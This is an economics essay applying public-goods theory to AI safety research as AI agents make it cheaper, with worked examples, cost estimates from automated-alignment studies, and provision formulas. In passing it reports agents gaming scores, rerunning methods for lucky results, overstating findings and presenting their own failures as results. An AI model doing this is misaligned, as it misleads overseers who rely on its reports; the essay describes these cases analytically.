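# Voluntary provision of public goods when production gets cheaper, and what follows for AI safety research

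## Public goods, voluntary provision and the ways to measure a shortfall

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. A radio broadcast is a standard example, because an extra listener takes nothing from the rest and the station cannot choose who tunes in. When people pay for a public good voluntarily, they tend to buy too little of it, because each person weighs the cost against their own benefit and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

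AI safety research is largely a public good, and AI systems have begun to do some of it at a much lower cost than people. If the research becomes far cheaper, will voluntary funders supply close to the right amount, or will the right amount also grow, so that they supply the same fraction of it as before? Decades ago, economists studying charities, armies and clean air worked out most of the theory needed to answer this.

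### Which safety research is a public good

A public good must meet two conditions, and few goods satisfy both perfectly. In the textbook chapter *Public Goods*, Jean Hindriks and Gareth Myles call them nonrivalry (my use leaves as much for you) and nonexcludability (nobody can keep you out). A television signal is nonrival, but the broadcaster can scramble it and sell decoders, which makes it a club good. The economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition, quoted in *Private Good, Externality, Public Good*, required only nonrivalry, meaning that one person's consumption leads to "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Both conditions matter for voluntary payment, because a seller who can exclude people can also charge them.

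Published methods and open tests fit the definition well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that public tests of the most capable AI models qualify because one group's use of a test does not stop another group from using it, and regulators, corporate buyers and the public all benefit from the results without having paid. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, take a similar view of safety knowledge, though they point out that the computing power, funding and specialists needed to produce it are scarce. A fix that a company patents or keeps secret does not fit, because the company can exclude others from using it. Even a secret fix may protect bystanders from the company's own product, though, so some of the benefit can be public when the technique is private.

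It is also unclear whether contributions to safety research add up. Cuts in carbon emissions add up because the climate responds to the total, whoever makes them, but defence against an asteroid needs one successful mission, and ten half-missions are useless. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, borrowed this distinction from the economist Scott Barrett and put the technical problems of controlling a superintelligent AI in the asteroid class, which Barrett calls "single best effort". Wulfsohn guessed that governments would probably make a substantial attempt at those problems if they were leading the development of such an AI and not racing each other, because a single country often gains enough from a good of this class to pay for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues place different parts of the field in different classes. Shared standards for assessing AI systems need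 contributions from many parties, they argue, while an advance in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) might need only one success. The standard model of voluntary provision adds contributions together, so it suits tests, standards and the steady accumulation of results better than breakthroughs.

### Why voluntary provision falls short

G is the total quantity of the public good, and p is its unit cost, meaning the cost of one more unit with all inputs included. A provider's marginal benefit is what one more unit is worth to that provider, and it usually shrinks as G grows. Someone who takes other people's contributions as given will keep buying until their own marginal benefit falls to p, because the next unit would cost them more than it is worth to them. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, derives this rule from a household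 budget in which each person divides an income between private goods and the public good at given prices. Contributions form a Nash equilibrium when each provider's contribution is the best one for that provider given what the others contribute. The total of these equilibrium contributions is voluntary provision, G_N.

The efficient level, G*, follows a different rule. A loaf of bread feeds one household, so only that household's benefit counts. One more unit of a public good benefits everybody at once, so it is worth producing as long as the benefits summed over everyone exceed its cost. Economists call this the Samuelson condition. Side by side, with MB for marginal benefit and n providers:

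- Voluntary provision: MB_i(G_N) = p, for each provider i
- Efficient level: MB_1(G*) + MB_2(G*) + … + MB_n(G*) = p

At G_N, each of the n providers has a marginal benefit of p, so their marginal benefits sum to n times p. The group would value one more unit at n times its cost, but nobody buys it. Marginal benefits shrink as the quantity grows, so the sum falls to p only at G*, which is larger than G_N.

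Suppose four AI companies fund open safety tests that cost $40,000 each. The first test is worth $98,000 to each company, the second $96,000, and so on, so test number G is worth 100 − 2G thousand dollars to each. These values do not depend on a company's wealth. A company stops funding tests when 100 − 2G = 40, which gives G_N = 30. The Samuelson condition is 4 × (100 − 2G) = 40, which gives G* = 45.

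A company that paid for the 31st test alone would spend $40,000 to gain $38,000, while the other three would gain $38,000 each and pay nothing. This leads to free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing because one benefits from other people's contributions anyway. But if all four agreed to fund one more test each, each would spend $40,000 and gain $140,000 from the four new tests. Hindriks and Myles prove that, in general, everyone can gain if they all raise their purchases together from the Nash equilibrium.

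The example fixes the total at 30 tests but not who pays for them. One company could fund all 30, or the four could split them. If the companies valued tests differently, those that cared least might well contribute nothing, and for them the rule would be that marginal benefit is at or below p, rather than equal to it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes, works through the possible outcomes for two payers: neither contributes, only one does, or both do.

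The Samuelson sum includes the benefits to everyone, even people who never pay. Suppose each test is also worth $24,000 to people outside the four companies. Voluntary provision stays at 30 tests because the companies ignore this benefit, but the efficient number rises to 48. This case is probably more realistic for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many potential harms from AI systems fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, and concludes that we should strongly suspect that it is undersupplied.

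*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain in which one provider of a language model sells to several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value its investment creates. Competition generally pushes the downstream firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The efficient level for society is higher than that, so these firms may still invest too little. But some safety work wins customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

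The Nash assumption is that each provider treats the others' contributions as fixed. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, concede that this is hard to defend as a literal description of two people and easier to accept in a large group. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so they are closer to the small-group case, where the assumption is harder to defend. A different assumption can change the result a great deal. If each of the four companies believed that the others would match whatever it did, it would expect four tests for every one it paid for, and would carry on until there were 45 in total, the efficient number. Cornes and Sandler call this sort of reasoning "Kantian" behaviour and suggest that it might occur in small groups. But without some reason to expect matching, a company that acted on this belief would pay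 for more tests while its rivals cut back.

### Four ways to measure the shortfall

"Too little" can mean several things, so it helps to distinguish them before considering changes in cost. The table gives four measures and their values for the four companies, leaving out the benefit to outsiders.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Provision ratio, R | G_N / G* | 30/45 = 0.67 |
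| Gap in units | G* − G_N | 15 tests |
| Gap in spending | p × (G* − G_N) | $600,000 |
| Welfare loss | Summed benefits of the missing units, minus their cost | $840,000 |

The proportional shortfall is one minus the provision ratio, or a third in this example. The welfare loss is the sum of the net gains forgone on the 15 tests from the 31st to the 45th. The 31st test would be worth $152,000 to the four companies together and cost $40,000, a net gain of $112,000. The net gain falls by $8,000 with each further test and reaches zero at the 45th, so the total loss is $840,000.

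The provision ratio goes back to Cornes and Sandler, who call it an index of easy riding. Economists of the time took for granted that no measure of the extent of easy riding existed, and Cornes and Sandler supplied one. They use a diagram that plots one person's purchases of the public good against another's, and divide the distance from the origin to the Nash equilibrium by the distance from the origin to the optimum. The index lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a lot of easy riding. They preferred "easy" to "free" because a free ride suggests a contribution of zero, whereas most people who under-contribute still contribute something.

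They also warned readers not to treat the index as a measure of welfare. If the example had forty companies instead of four, all valuing tests in the same way, voluntary provision would still be 30, because each company would still stop when its own benefit had fallen to $40,000. The efficient number would rise only to 49, since the 50th test is worth nothing to anybody. The ratio would therefore fall only from 0.67 to 0.61, but the welfare loss would rise from $840,000 to about $14.4 million, because each missing test would have helped forty companies.

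The same example bears on an old claim about group size. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups do worse at supplying themselves with public goods. Cornes and Sandler distinguish two things this could mean: each person's contribution might dwindle to nothing as the group grows, or the ratio of actual to optimal contributions might. With these companies the first happens and the second does not. Forty of them splitting 30 tests fund less than one each, yet R never drops below 0.61 however many more join. (Larger groups can even ride less easily when contributing also brings the contributor some private benefit.)

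A fall in cost can move the four measures in different directions. If p halved and both G_N and G* doubled, for instance, the ratio would not change, the gap in units would double and the gap in spending would stay the same. Cheaper research would then appear to have made matters worse if we counted only the missing studies, and to have made no difference if we looked only at the ratio. The question about AI safety research is about proportion, so R is the natural measure to follow first. The welfare loss should be included even when the ratio is reassuring, because it measures how much the answer matters.

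### Where the theory comes from, and the steps in applying it

Samuelson set out the efficiency condition in 1954. Olson asked why groups fail to meet it, and described an exception, the "privileged group", in which some member gains enough from the good to provide it whatever the others do. According to a 2020 review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a handful of papers from the 1970s and early 1980s then showed that voluntary provision is inefficient, but were inconclusive on what happens as the number of contributors changes. Warr proved in 1983 that moving income among contributors leaves the total unchanged, a result known as neutrality. In *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian gave the general model that most later work uses. They showed that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium under weak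 assumptions, and analysed how far government provision crowds out private contributions. Faias and colleagues report that economists have since applied the model to military alliances, global environmental problems and open-source software.

To apply this to a fall in cost, one first has to work out the unit cost, p, before and after the fall, because cheap labour does not make research cheap if computing power and human checking still cost what they did. One can then calculate G_N and G* at both costs and see how each of the four measures changes. The changes depend on how readily people buy more of the public good when it gets cheaper, so the next step is to find out which kinds of demand narrow the shortfall and which widen it. These steps assume that every provider faces the same cost, so one then has to drop that assumption and ask who gets the cheaper technology, and whether the others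 contribute less in response. One then adds the private motives for contributing, such as reputation, a safer product to sell, or the satisfaction of giving. It is sensible to reach a judgement on AI safety research only after checking the predictions against experiments and earlier falls in the cost of other public goods.

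## Measuring how far the cost of safety research has fallen

To use the theory, we need a value of p before the fall and another after it. In Warr's household budget, p is the relative cost, which compares the unit cost of a finished result with the cost of whatever else the provider could have bought. Most of the figures that people quote for cheap AI research measure something else. The price of an hour of research labour, for example, leaves out the other inputs and the failed attempts, which the unit cost includes.

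The $40,000 safety test from the four-company example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose $20,000 pays for about 133 hours of research labour at $150 an hour, and the rest pays for computing power and for people to design and check the test. If an AI agent does those 133 hours of work at $4 an hour, the price of labour has fallen by 97 per cent, but the test still costs about $20,500. If the cost of the companies' other projects has also halved, safety tests are no cheaper relative to those projects than before.

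### April 2026: nine agents and one well-defined problem

Most of the numbers come from two studies at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Both used automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments on making AI systems behave as intended.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the gap is fully closed. If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the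 time and a strong model trained on correct answers were right 80 per cent of the time, a score of 0.5 would mean that the model taught by the weak teacher was right 70 per cent of the time.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand, and the best scored 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, sharing their findings and code, and scored 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this figure covers the agents' tokens (the fragments of text AI companies bill by) and the cost of training models in the experiments. It does not cover the time of the people who built the datasets and the scoring system.

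At $150 an hour, which is what Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study, a person costs about seven times as much per hour as these agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours and cost $16,800, not counting computing. The agents took about seven times as many hours, so their project cost nearly the same as the human one.

The saving appears only when we adjust for the quality of the result. Dividing cost by the share of the gap recovered gives about $73,000 per full gap recovered for the two people and $18,600 for the agents, so the cost per unit of progress fell by roughly three quarters. This calculation is crude because the two people were tuning old methods rather than inventing new ones, and nobody knows how much more they would have achieved with another week. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so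 0.97 somewhat overstates their performance.

The cost also depends on what counts as a finished result. The agents' best method scored 0.94 when the researchers applied it to mathematics problems but only 0.47 on computer code, and another good method worked on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one method in the production training of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. The model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a score of 0.78 on the original problem, against 0.97 for the best.) The researchers suspect that they set up the trial badly, and they tested only one idea. Still, if a finished result means a method that improves a commercial model, the $18,000 spent had not yet produced one.

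### August 2026: ten failures at $4 an hour

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, widened the test to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because of how it is presented). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one H200, a high-end AI chip. A separate program then scored the resulting model on three to five public benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.

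The best methods closed much of the distance to a perfect score on some problems and less on others, ranging from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could try again well over a hundred times. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. Chen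 and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in API inference (the charge for running the model) and a human researcher costs $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours costs $960, less than the $1,200 for a human to spend the full eight hours on a single idea.

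The $4 excludes the chips used to train the methods. With about 150 methods per failure, training alone took some 75 chip-hours, and scoring took more. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, this would bring the cost of an agent-hour to perhaps $5 or $6. Unlike the $4 from August, the $22 from April includes model training, and the experiments also differed, so the two figures don't show that automated research became five times cheaper in four months.

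The August study also had more success with a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained, released model. Anthropic describes the winning recipe as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. This does not establish that costs fell by the same factor, because Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, whereas production training has to deal with many others. They also did not check whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

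### What stays expensive

Somebody has to design the tests. For each candidate benchmark in the August study, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand to check that it measured the right behaviour. One good benchmark is not enough. When Chen and colleagues let agents work against a single test of prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. On two related tests the agents had not worked against, it closed 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint on alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which are themselves public goods when published.

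Checking results also takes work, because agents cheat. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and skipped the teacher. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. In August, a monitoring model flagged only 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), mostly for rerunning an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. Wen and colleagues report that they understood the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect that to change if agents come up with ideas that people find hard to follow.

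Results obtained honestly can also mislead. For two of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues used simulated conversations to audit methods from different parts of the ranking. Models trained with middling methods were much safer than those trained with the worst, but the best methods added little further improvement. On deception, the winner scored 5.7 on a ten-point scale of bad behaviour, slightly worse than the median method's 5.4. With only four methods per failure this is weak evidence, but it suggests that benchmark points are a poor unit of output. The check on general abilities was also loose, since the methods passed even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them.

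Half an hour on one chip is very little computing power, but Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days, so each experiment would need many long runs. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends. *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with spending growing about fourfold a year.

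Research costs are probably hardest to reduce for problems that can't be scored automatically. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy. Chen and colleagues give the example of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Without a benchmark to show whether a fix works, a person has to judge it, and a person who judges badly can miss an agent's mistakes.

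Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work give some idea of how agents do on less tidy problems. In October 2026 its staff gave six models 11 tasks drawn from their own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that an employee would have to meet, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

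*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None reached the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A score of 65 per cent does not cut the labour cost by 65 per cent, because someone still has to find and fix the faults. The saving becomes large once a model is reliable enough that nobody needs to redo its work. Epoch has reached that point with basic charts, which it dropped from the October test because a model usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt.

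### From the price of an hour to the cost of a result

Let s be the share of the old unit cost that paid for labour which agents now do. Let w₀ be the old price of an hour of that labour and w₁ the new one. If each result still takes the same quantity of every input (economists call this fixed proportions), and the other inputs cost what they did before, then:

p₁ / p₀ = (1 − s) + s × (w₁ / w₀)

The fall from $150 to $4 makes w₁/w₀ equal to 0.027. If labour makes up half of the unit cost, the new unit cost is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027, or about 0.51 of the old one. If labour makes up 90 per cent, the new unit cost is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 0.12 of the old one.

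| Share of old cost that agents take over | New unit cost, as a fraction of the old | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 8.1 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 37.5 |

So the share matters far more than the hourly price. The 60 per cent row could describe a project where labour is 90 per cent of the cost but people still do a third of it, because they design the tests and check the results. That project gets 2.4 times cheaper, rather than the 8.1 times it would if agents did all the labour. A share of 90 per cent seems possible for research against existing benchmarks. For open-ended research I would put it well below half, since people still have to review everything the agents produce.

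The formula also sets one agent-hour equal to one human hour. If agents need seven times as many hours as humans, as they did in April, the new unit cost rises to 0.59 of the old one when labour made up half of the old cost, and to 0.27 when it made up 90 per cent.

The cost of a research result includes the cost of failed projects, which is easy to forget. If a project costs $5,000 and one in four produces something that holds up, a result costs $20,000 on average. If agents halve the cost of a project but their projects succeed only half as often as those of human researchers, a result still costs $20,000. Published studies tend to give the cost of a run that worked, so the costs of earlier development runs and later attempts to use the method elsewhere need to be added.

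Fixed proportions is a cautious assumption in one respect. If other prices stay the same, a laboratory's costs cannot be higher than the formula gives, because it can always keep its old mix of inputs. They will be lower if it can substitute cheap labour for something expensive. A common alternative is the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which each input keeps a constant share of total cost. The ratio of new cost to old is then (w₁/w₀) raised to the power s, labour's share, which gives 0.16 when that share is half and 0.04 when it is 90 per cent.

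There is some evidence for substitution. Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. But every attempt in the August study needed its own half-hour on a chip, however little the agent cost, so cheap labour was replacing skilled judgement, not computing power. Fixed proportions therefore looks closer to the truth for research that depends on experiments. Even the fixed-proportions estimate of unit cost would be too low if the extra demand also raised the price of chips. If labour made up half the original cost, a doubling in the price of everything else would leave the unit cost at 1.01 times its old level.

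### Why falling AI prices add little

The price of using AI has fallen quickly, though this is not the same as a fall in the cost of research. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as a faster fall than for any other transformative technology in history. Estimates vary widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

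These figures hold performance fixed, but researchers usually want the best model they can get. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. Prices for the best models do sometimes fall. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than its predecessor. But the cost of a study also depends on how many tokens it uses, including those used on dead ends. Total spending can also rise while prices fall, and Stewart notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is soaring.

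Once agents cost $4 an hour, further price falls hardly affect the unit cost. Another 13-fold fall would take an agent-hour to about 31 cents. This would lower the unit cost from 0.51 to 0.50 of its original level if labour made up half of the original cost, and from 0.12 to 0.10 if labour made up 90 per cent. Better agents could lower the unit cost much more by taking over work that people still do or by wasting fewer experiments.

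### Whether capability research gets cheaper too

The models that do safety research also do capability research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, so how far the relative cost of safety research falls depends on who is paying. A charitable foundation that funds safety research would otherwise spend its money on things like malaria nets, which AI has not made much cheaper, so nearly all of the fall in unit cost is a fall in relative cost. An AI company would otherwise spend much of the money on capability research. If both kinds of research halve in cost, the company can afford more of each, but it still gives up as much capability research for each safety result as before.

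The costs of safety and capability research need not fall at the same rate, and small differences in the share of work that agents take over can greatly change the relative cost. Suppose agents can take over half of the cost of safety research and 80 per cent of the cost of capability research. Their unit costs fall to 0.51 and 0.22 of their old levels, so the cost of safety research relative to capability research rises to 2.3 times its old level, even though both are cheaper in dollars. If agents could take over 90 per cent of safety research and only half of capability research, the relative cost of safety research would fall to about a quarter of its old level.

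Anthropic's researchers lean towards the first possibility. They say that alignment research, unlike capability research, often involves problems with no clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. However, capability research may need more computing power for each hour of labour, and cheap agents don't reduce that cost.

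In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested agents on capability research. They gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and both overstated their results in their reports, so the researchers had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match its technique.

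Together with the August study, this is only weak evidence that agents are better at safety research, because the two experiments set very different standards. In August the agents had to beat ideas that people had written in a day and could not revise, while Owen and Bye asked for something as good as a finished research paper. Neither experiment compares the cost of a safety result with that of a capability result of similar difficulty.

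*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, with alignment and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) as separate fields. The benchmark may help if the cost of each successful task in these two fields is tracked from one model to the next. Without such data, it is reasonable to assume that relative cost has not changed for an AI company and then see how much the answer depends on that assumption. For an outside funder of research that AI agents can largely do, a better starting point is that the cost has fallen to between 0.12 and 0.51 of its old level.

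## Calculating voluntary and efficient provision before and after the fall

A fall in unit cost raises both voluntary provision and the efficient level, so the provision ratio improves only if voluntary provision rises by a larger percentage. In the simplest version of the standard model, both rise by the same percentage and the ratio doesn't change. Anyone who expects cheaper research to close the shortfall therefore has to explain how their case differs from this version. The formulas below are derived from the standard model and checked against published examples.

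### Providers who spend a fixed share of their income

Suppose n identical providers each have income w and Cobb–Douglas preferences. A provider with x of private goods has utility x^(1−α) × G^α, where G is the total amount of the public good. Acting alone, a provider would spend a fixed share α of income on the public good, whatever its price.

The efficient level is the easier one to calculate. With these preferences, the Samuelson condition holds when the group as a whole spends the share α of its combined income, nw. At a unit cost of p, that buys:

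G* = nαw / p

A provider acting voluntarily also benefits from what the others buy. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, describe such a person as having a "full income", which is their own money plus the value of everyone else's contributions. With Cobb–Douglas preferences, the provider wants total spending on the public good to be the share α of this full income, and tops up the others' contributions to reach it. The model in *On the private provision of public goods* has only one equilibrium, so identical providers must all contribute the same amount, and the others' contributions make up (n−1)/n of the total. Total spending is therefore:

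pG_N = α × (w + pG_N × (n−1)/n)

Solving for G_N gives:

G_N = nαw / (p × (n(1−α) + α)) = G* / (n(1−α) + α)

The provision ratio follows at once:

R = 1 / (n(1−α) + α)

The formulas for voluntary and efficient provision both include cost, which cancels from their ratio. The table shows this for ten providers who each have an income of 100 and would spend a tenth of it on the good if providing it alone.

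| | p = 1 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient level, G* | 100 | 1,000 |
| Voluntary provision, G_N | 11 | 110 |
| Provision ratio, R | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gap in units | 89 | 890 |
| Voluntary spending | 11 | 11 |
| Gap in spending | 89 | 89 |

A provider acting alone would spend 10. Ten of them together spend only 11, because each cuts back almost as much as the others put in. When the unit cost falls to a tenth, they still spend 11 and get ten times as many units. The efficient total stays at 100 and also buys ten times as many, so the gap between efficient and voluntary provision, measured in units, grows tenfold.

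To see why the ratio stays the same, suppose the public good is sold in packs of ten after the fall, so that a pack costs what a single unit used to cost. People with Cobb–Douglas preferences care about proportional changes in the public good, so they choose between packs and private goods as they used to choose between units and private goods, and they buy 11 packs when the efficient number is 100.

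The welfare loss doesn't change either. At both costs, everyone would need about 15 per cent more income under voluntary provision to be as well off as they would be at the efficient level with their present incomes.

Two published examples agree with the formula. In Cornes and Hartley's, each provider has an income of 1 and a utility equal to private goods multiplied by the public good, so α is 1/2. Together, n providers with the same unit cost c supply n/((n+1)c). The efficient level is half the group's income divided by the unit cost, or n/(2c), so the ratio is 2/(n+1), as the formula predicts. In Gauthier's lecture slides, *Undergraduate Public Finance*, two people each have an income of 100 and would spend a third of it on fireworks if alone. Together they buy 40, while the efficient amount is about 67. The ratio is 0.6, which matches the formula for n = 2 and α = 1/3.

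Cheaper private goods don't change R in this benchmark. Cornes and Hartley show that a contributor with Cobb–Douglas preferences gives the same amount when their private goods become cheaper. The efficient level doesn't change either, since the group should still spend the same share of its money on the public good. So if an AI company divides its budget between safety and capability research in fixed shares, the ratio stays the same even if capability research also becomes cheaper. Under other kinds of demand, cheaper capability research affects the ratio a good deal.

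### When willingness to pay does not depend on income

A safety test is a small purchase for a company with billions in revenue, and another billion might not change how much the company values the test. A second common version of the standard model covers providers like this.

The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* explain the assumption of quasilinear utility with two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, choosing how large a flat to rent. What each would pay for another square foot normally depends on how much money they have left for other things, so a single curve of their combined willingness to pay can be drawn only after specifying who has how much money. With quasilinear utility, each person's utility is the money they have left plus the value they put on the flat. The value of another square foot then depends only on the size of the flat, so the curve is the same however the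 money is divided.

Let D(p) be the quantity at which one more unit is worth exactly p to a single provider. Identical providers who act voluntarily stop there. At the efficient level, the marginal benefits of all n providers sum to p, so one more unit is worth only p/n to each of them. Hence:

- Voluntary provision: G_N = D(p)
- Efficient level: G* = D(p/n)

The formula for G_N doesn't include the number of providers. Cornes and Sandler also find this for preferences without an income effect.

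Voluntary and efficient provision lie on the same demand curve, voluntary provision at the full cost p and efficient provision at p/n, where n is the number of funders. If the cost falls by a factor of n, voluntary provision therefore rises to D(p/n), the old efficient level. The four companies that funded 30 safety tests at $40,000 each, when 45 would have been efficient, would fund 45 if the cost fell to $10,000 each. Larger groups need larger falls. If agents take over the work that made up 90 per cent of a project's old cost, and the whole project becomes 8.1 times cheaper, the fall is just enough for a group of eight, but a group of 40 would need a 40-fold fall.

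By then, however, the efficient level has moved to D(p/n²). At $10,000, a 46th test would be worth $8,000 to each company, or $32,000 in all, so the companies should buy it and continue to 48. The optimum moves only slightly here because the 50th test is worth nothing to anyone. Without such a limit, the optimum can move much further.

How far it moves depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the cost falls by one per cent. Suppose it is the same at every cost, so that D(p) = A × p^(−ε), where A is a constant that measures how much providers want the good. Then:

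- Voluntary provision: G_N = A × p^(−ε)
- Efficient level: G* = A × (p/n)^(−ε) = n^ε × A × p^(−ε)
- Provision ratio: R = n^(−ε)

The cost again cancels out of the ratio of voluntary to efficient provision. With four providers, the ratio is 0.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, 0.25 at an elasticity of 1, and 0.06 at an elasticity of 2. The ratio falls as demand becomes more elastic because the efficient level takes into account the benefit to all n providers, as if each faced an nth of the price. This lower price raises the efficient level more when demand is more elastic.

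An example in *Public Goods and Private Goods* agrees with the formula. Two people each value the public good at the square root of its quantity, and a unit costs 1. The efficient quantity is 1, but someone who considers only their own benefit buys a quarter of a unit. Square-root values imply an elasticity of 2, for which the formula also gives 2^(−2), or a quarter.

The two versions of the model give nearly the same ratio when the public good takes a small share of income. As α approaches zero, the Cobb–Douglas ratio approaches 1/n, which is also the constant-elasticity ratio when ε is 1. With ten providers, the Cobb–Douglas ratio is 0.11, close to the limit of 0.10.

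### How the welfare loss changes when the ratio does not

The harm done by the shortfall can change greatly even when the ratio of voluntary to efficient provision stays constant. The group values the first missing unit at n times its cost, so it forgoes a net gain of (n−1)p on that unit, and less on each later one until the gain reaches zero at the efficient level. With constant elasticity, these forgone gains shrink in proportion to p, so halving the cost halves the average loss per missing unit.

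The number of missing units, meanwhile, grows in proportion to p^(−ε). Multiplying the two gives:

Welfare loss ∝ p × p^(−ε) = p^(1−ε)

If ε is below 1, the loss shrinks towards zero as the cost falls, because the value of each missing unit falls faster than the number of missing units grows. If ε is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the loss stays the same, and if ε is above 1, the loss grows.

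Suppose the four companies still fund 30 tests at $40,000 each, but now have a constant elasticity of demand. Suppose the cost per test then falls to $10,000.

| Elasticity | Cost of a test | Voluntary tests | Efficient tests | R | Voluntary spending | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $40,000 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | 60 | 120 | 0.50 | $0.6m | $0.6m |
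| 1 | $40,000 | 30 | 120 | 0.25 | $1.2m | $3.1m |
| 1 | $10,000 | 120 | 480 | 0.25 | $1.2m | $3.1m |
| 2 | $40,000 | 30 | 480 | 0.06 | $1.2m | $10.8m |
| 2 | $10,000 | 480 | 7,680 | 0.06 | $4.8m | $43.2m |

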